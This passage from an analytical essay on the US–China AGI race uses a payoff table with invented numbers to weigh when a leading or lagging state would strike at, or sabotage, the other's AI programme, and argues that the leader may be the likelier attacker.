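The table gives the net value of each attack in three situations, using the same invented numbers as before. A positive value means the attack is worthwhile. The follower has a 10% chance of catching up when the leader is confident, and a 90% chance when the leader is about to lose its lead. When the two states are level, each sees a 50% chance that the other will break away and dominate.

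| Situation | Lagging state: strike | Lagging state: sabotage | Leader: strike | Leader: sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader confident of its lead | 3 | 7 | −13.4 | −1.2 |
| Leader about to lose its lead | −13 | −1 | −0.6 | 5.2 |
| Two level states | −5 | 3 | −5 | 3 |

As the lagging state's prospects improve, it has less reason to attack and the leader has more. The leader's motive is weaker, because it would lose only an advantage, while the lagging state is trying to escape domination. But in the second row, the leader's strike falls only 0.6 short of being worthwhile. Raising *M* from 40 to 42 would be enough to make up the difference, so a government that valued its lead slightly more would attack.

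A real leading state also has options that the table leaves out, such as tightening its security, withholding chips, keeping its best models private or spending more on research. A lagging state with no hope of catching up by definition has no such options left. So a short lag probably reduces the risk of open war, at least before anyone has AGI. It does much less to reduce sabotage, because at least one state gains from sabotage in every row of the table.

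When two states are level, the greatest danger is that both misjudge the race. In the example, a strike is worthwhile only for a state that thinks its rival has more than a 75% chance of breaking away. Both states could believe this about each other, though at least one would be wrong. Rendall and colleagues add that one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its systems, so each could go to war expecting to win.

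If one state did reach AGI well before the other, the reassurance would largely disappear. Confidence in catching up would still discourage the follower from attacking, but the leader would have better weapons, less to fear from retaliation and a clear date by which it would lose its advantage. Burdette and Demelash's finding suggests that analysts who watch only for a desperate attack by China may be overlooking the likelier attacker, the leading state.

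Beliefs in the two capitals make an attack by the leading state more plausible. Chinese leaders mostly seem to doubt that AI will bring a sudden, decisive leap, but the idea is far more popular among American companies and some of the officials they talk to. A short Chinese lag therefore worries Washington, which takes such a leap more seriously, while reassuring Beijing, which was not very frightened to begin with. So far Washington has responded with licences and export bans. If those stopped working while American officials still believed that the winner would take everything, covert sabotage of Chinese AI would be the next easiest thing to try.
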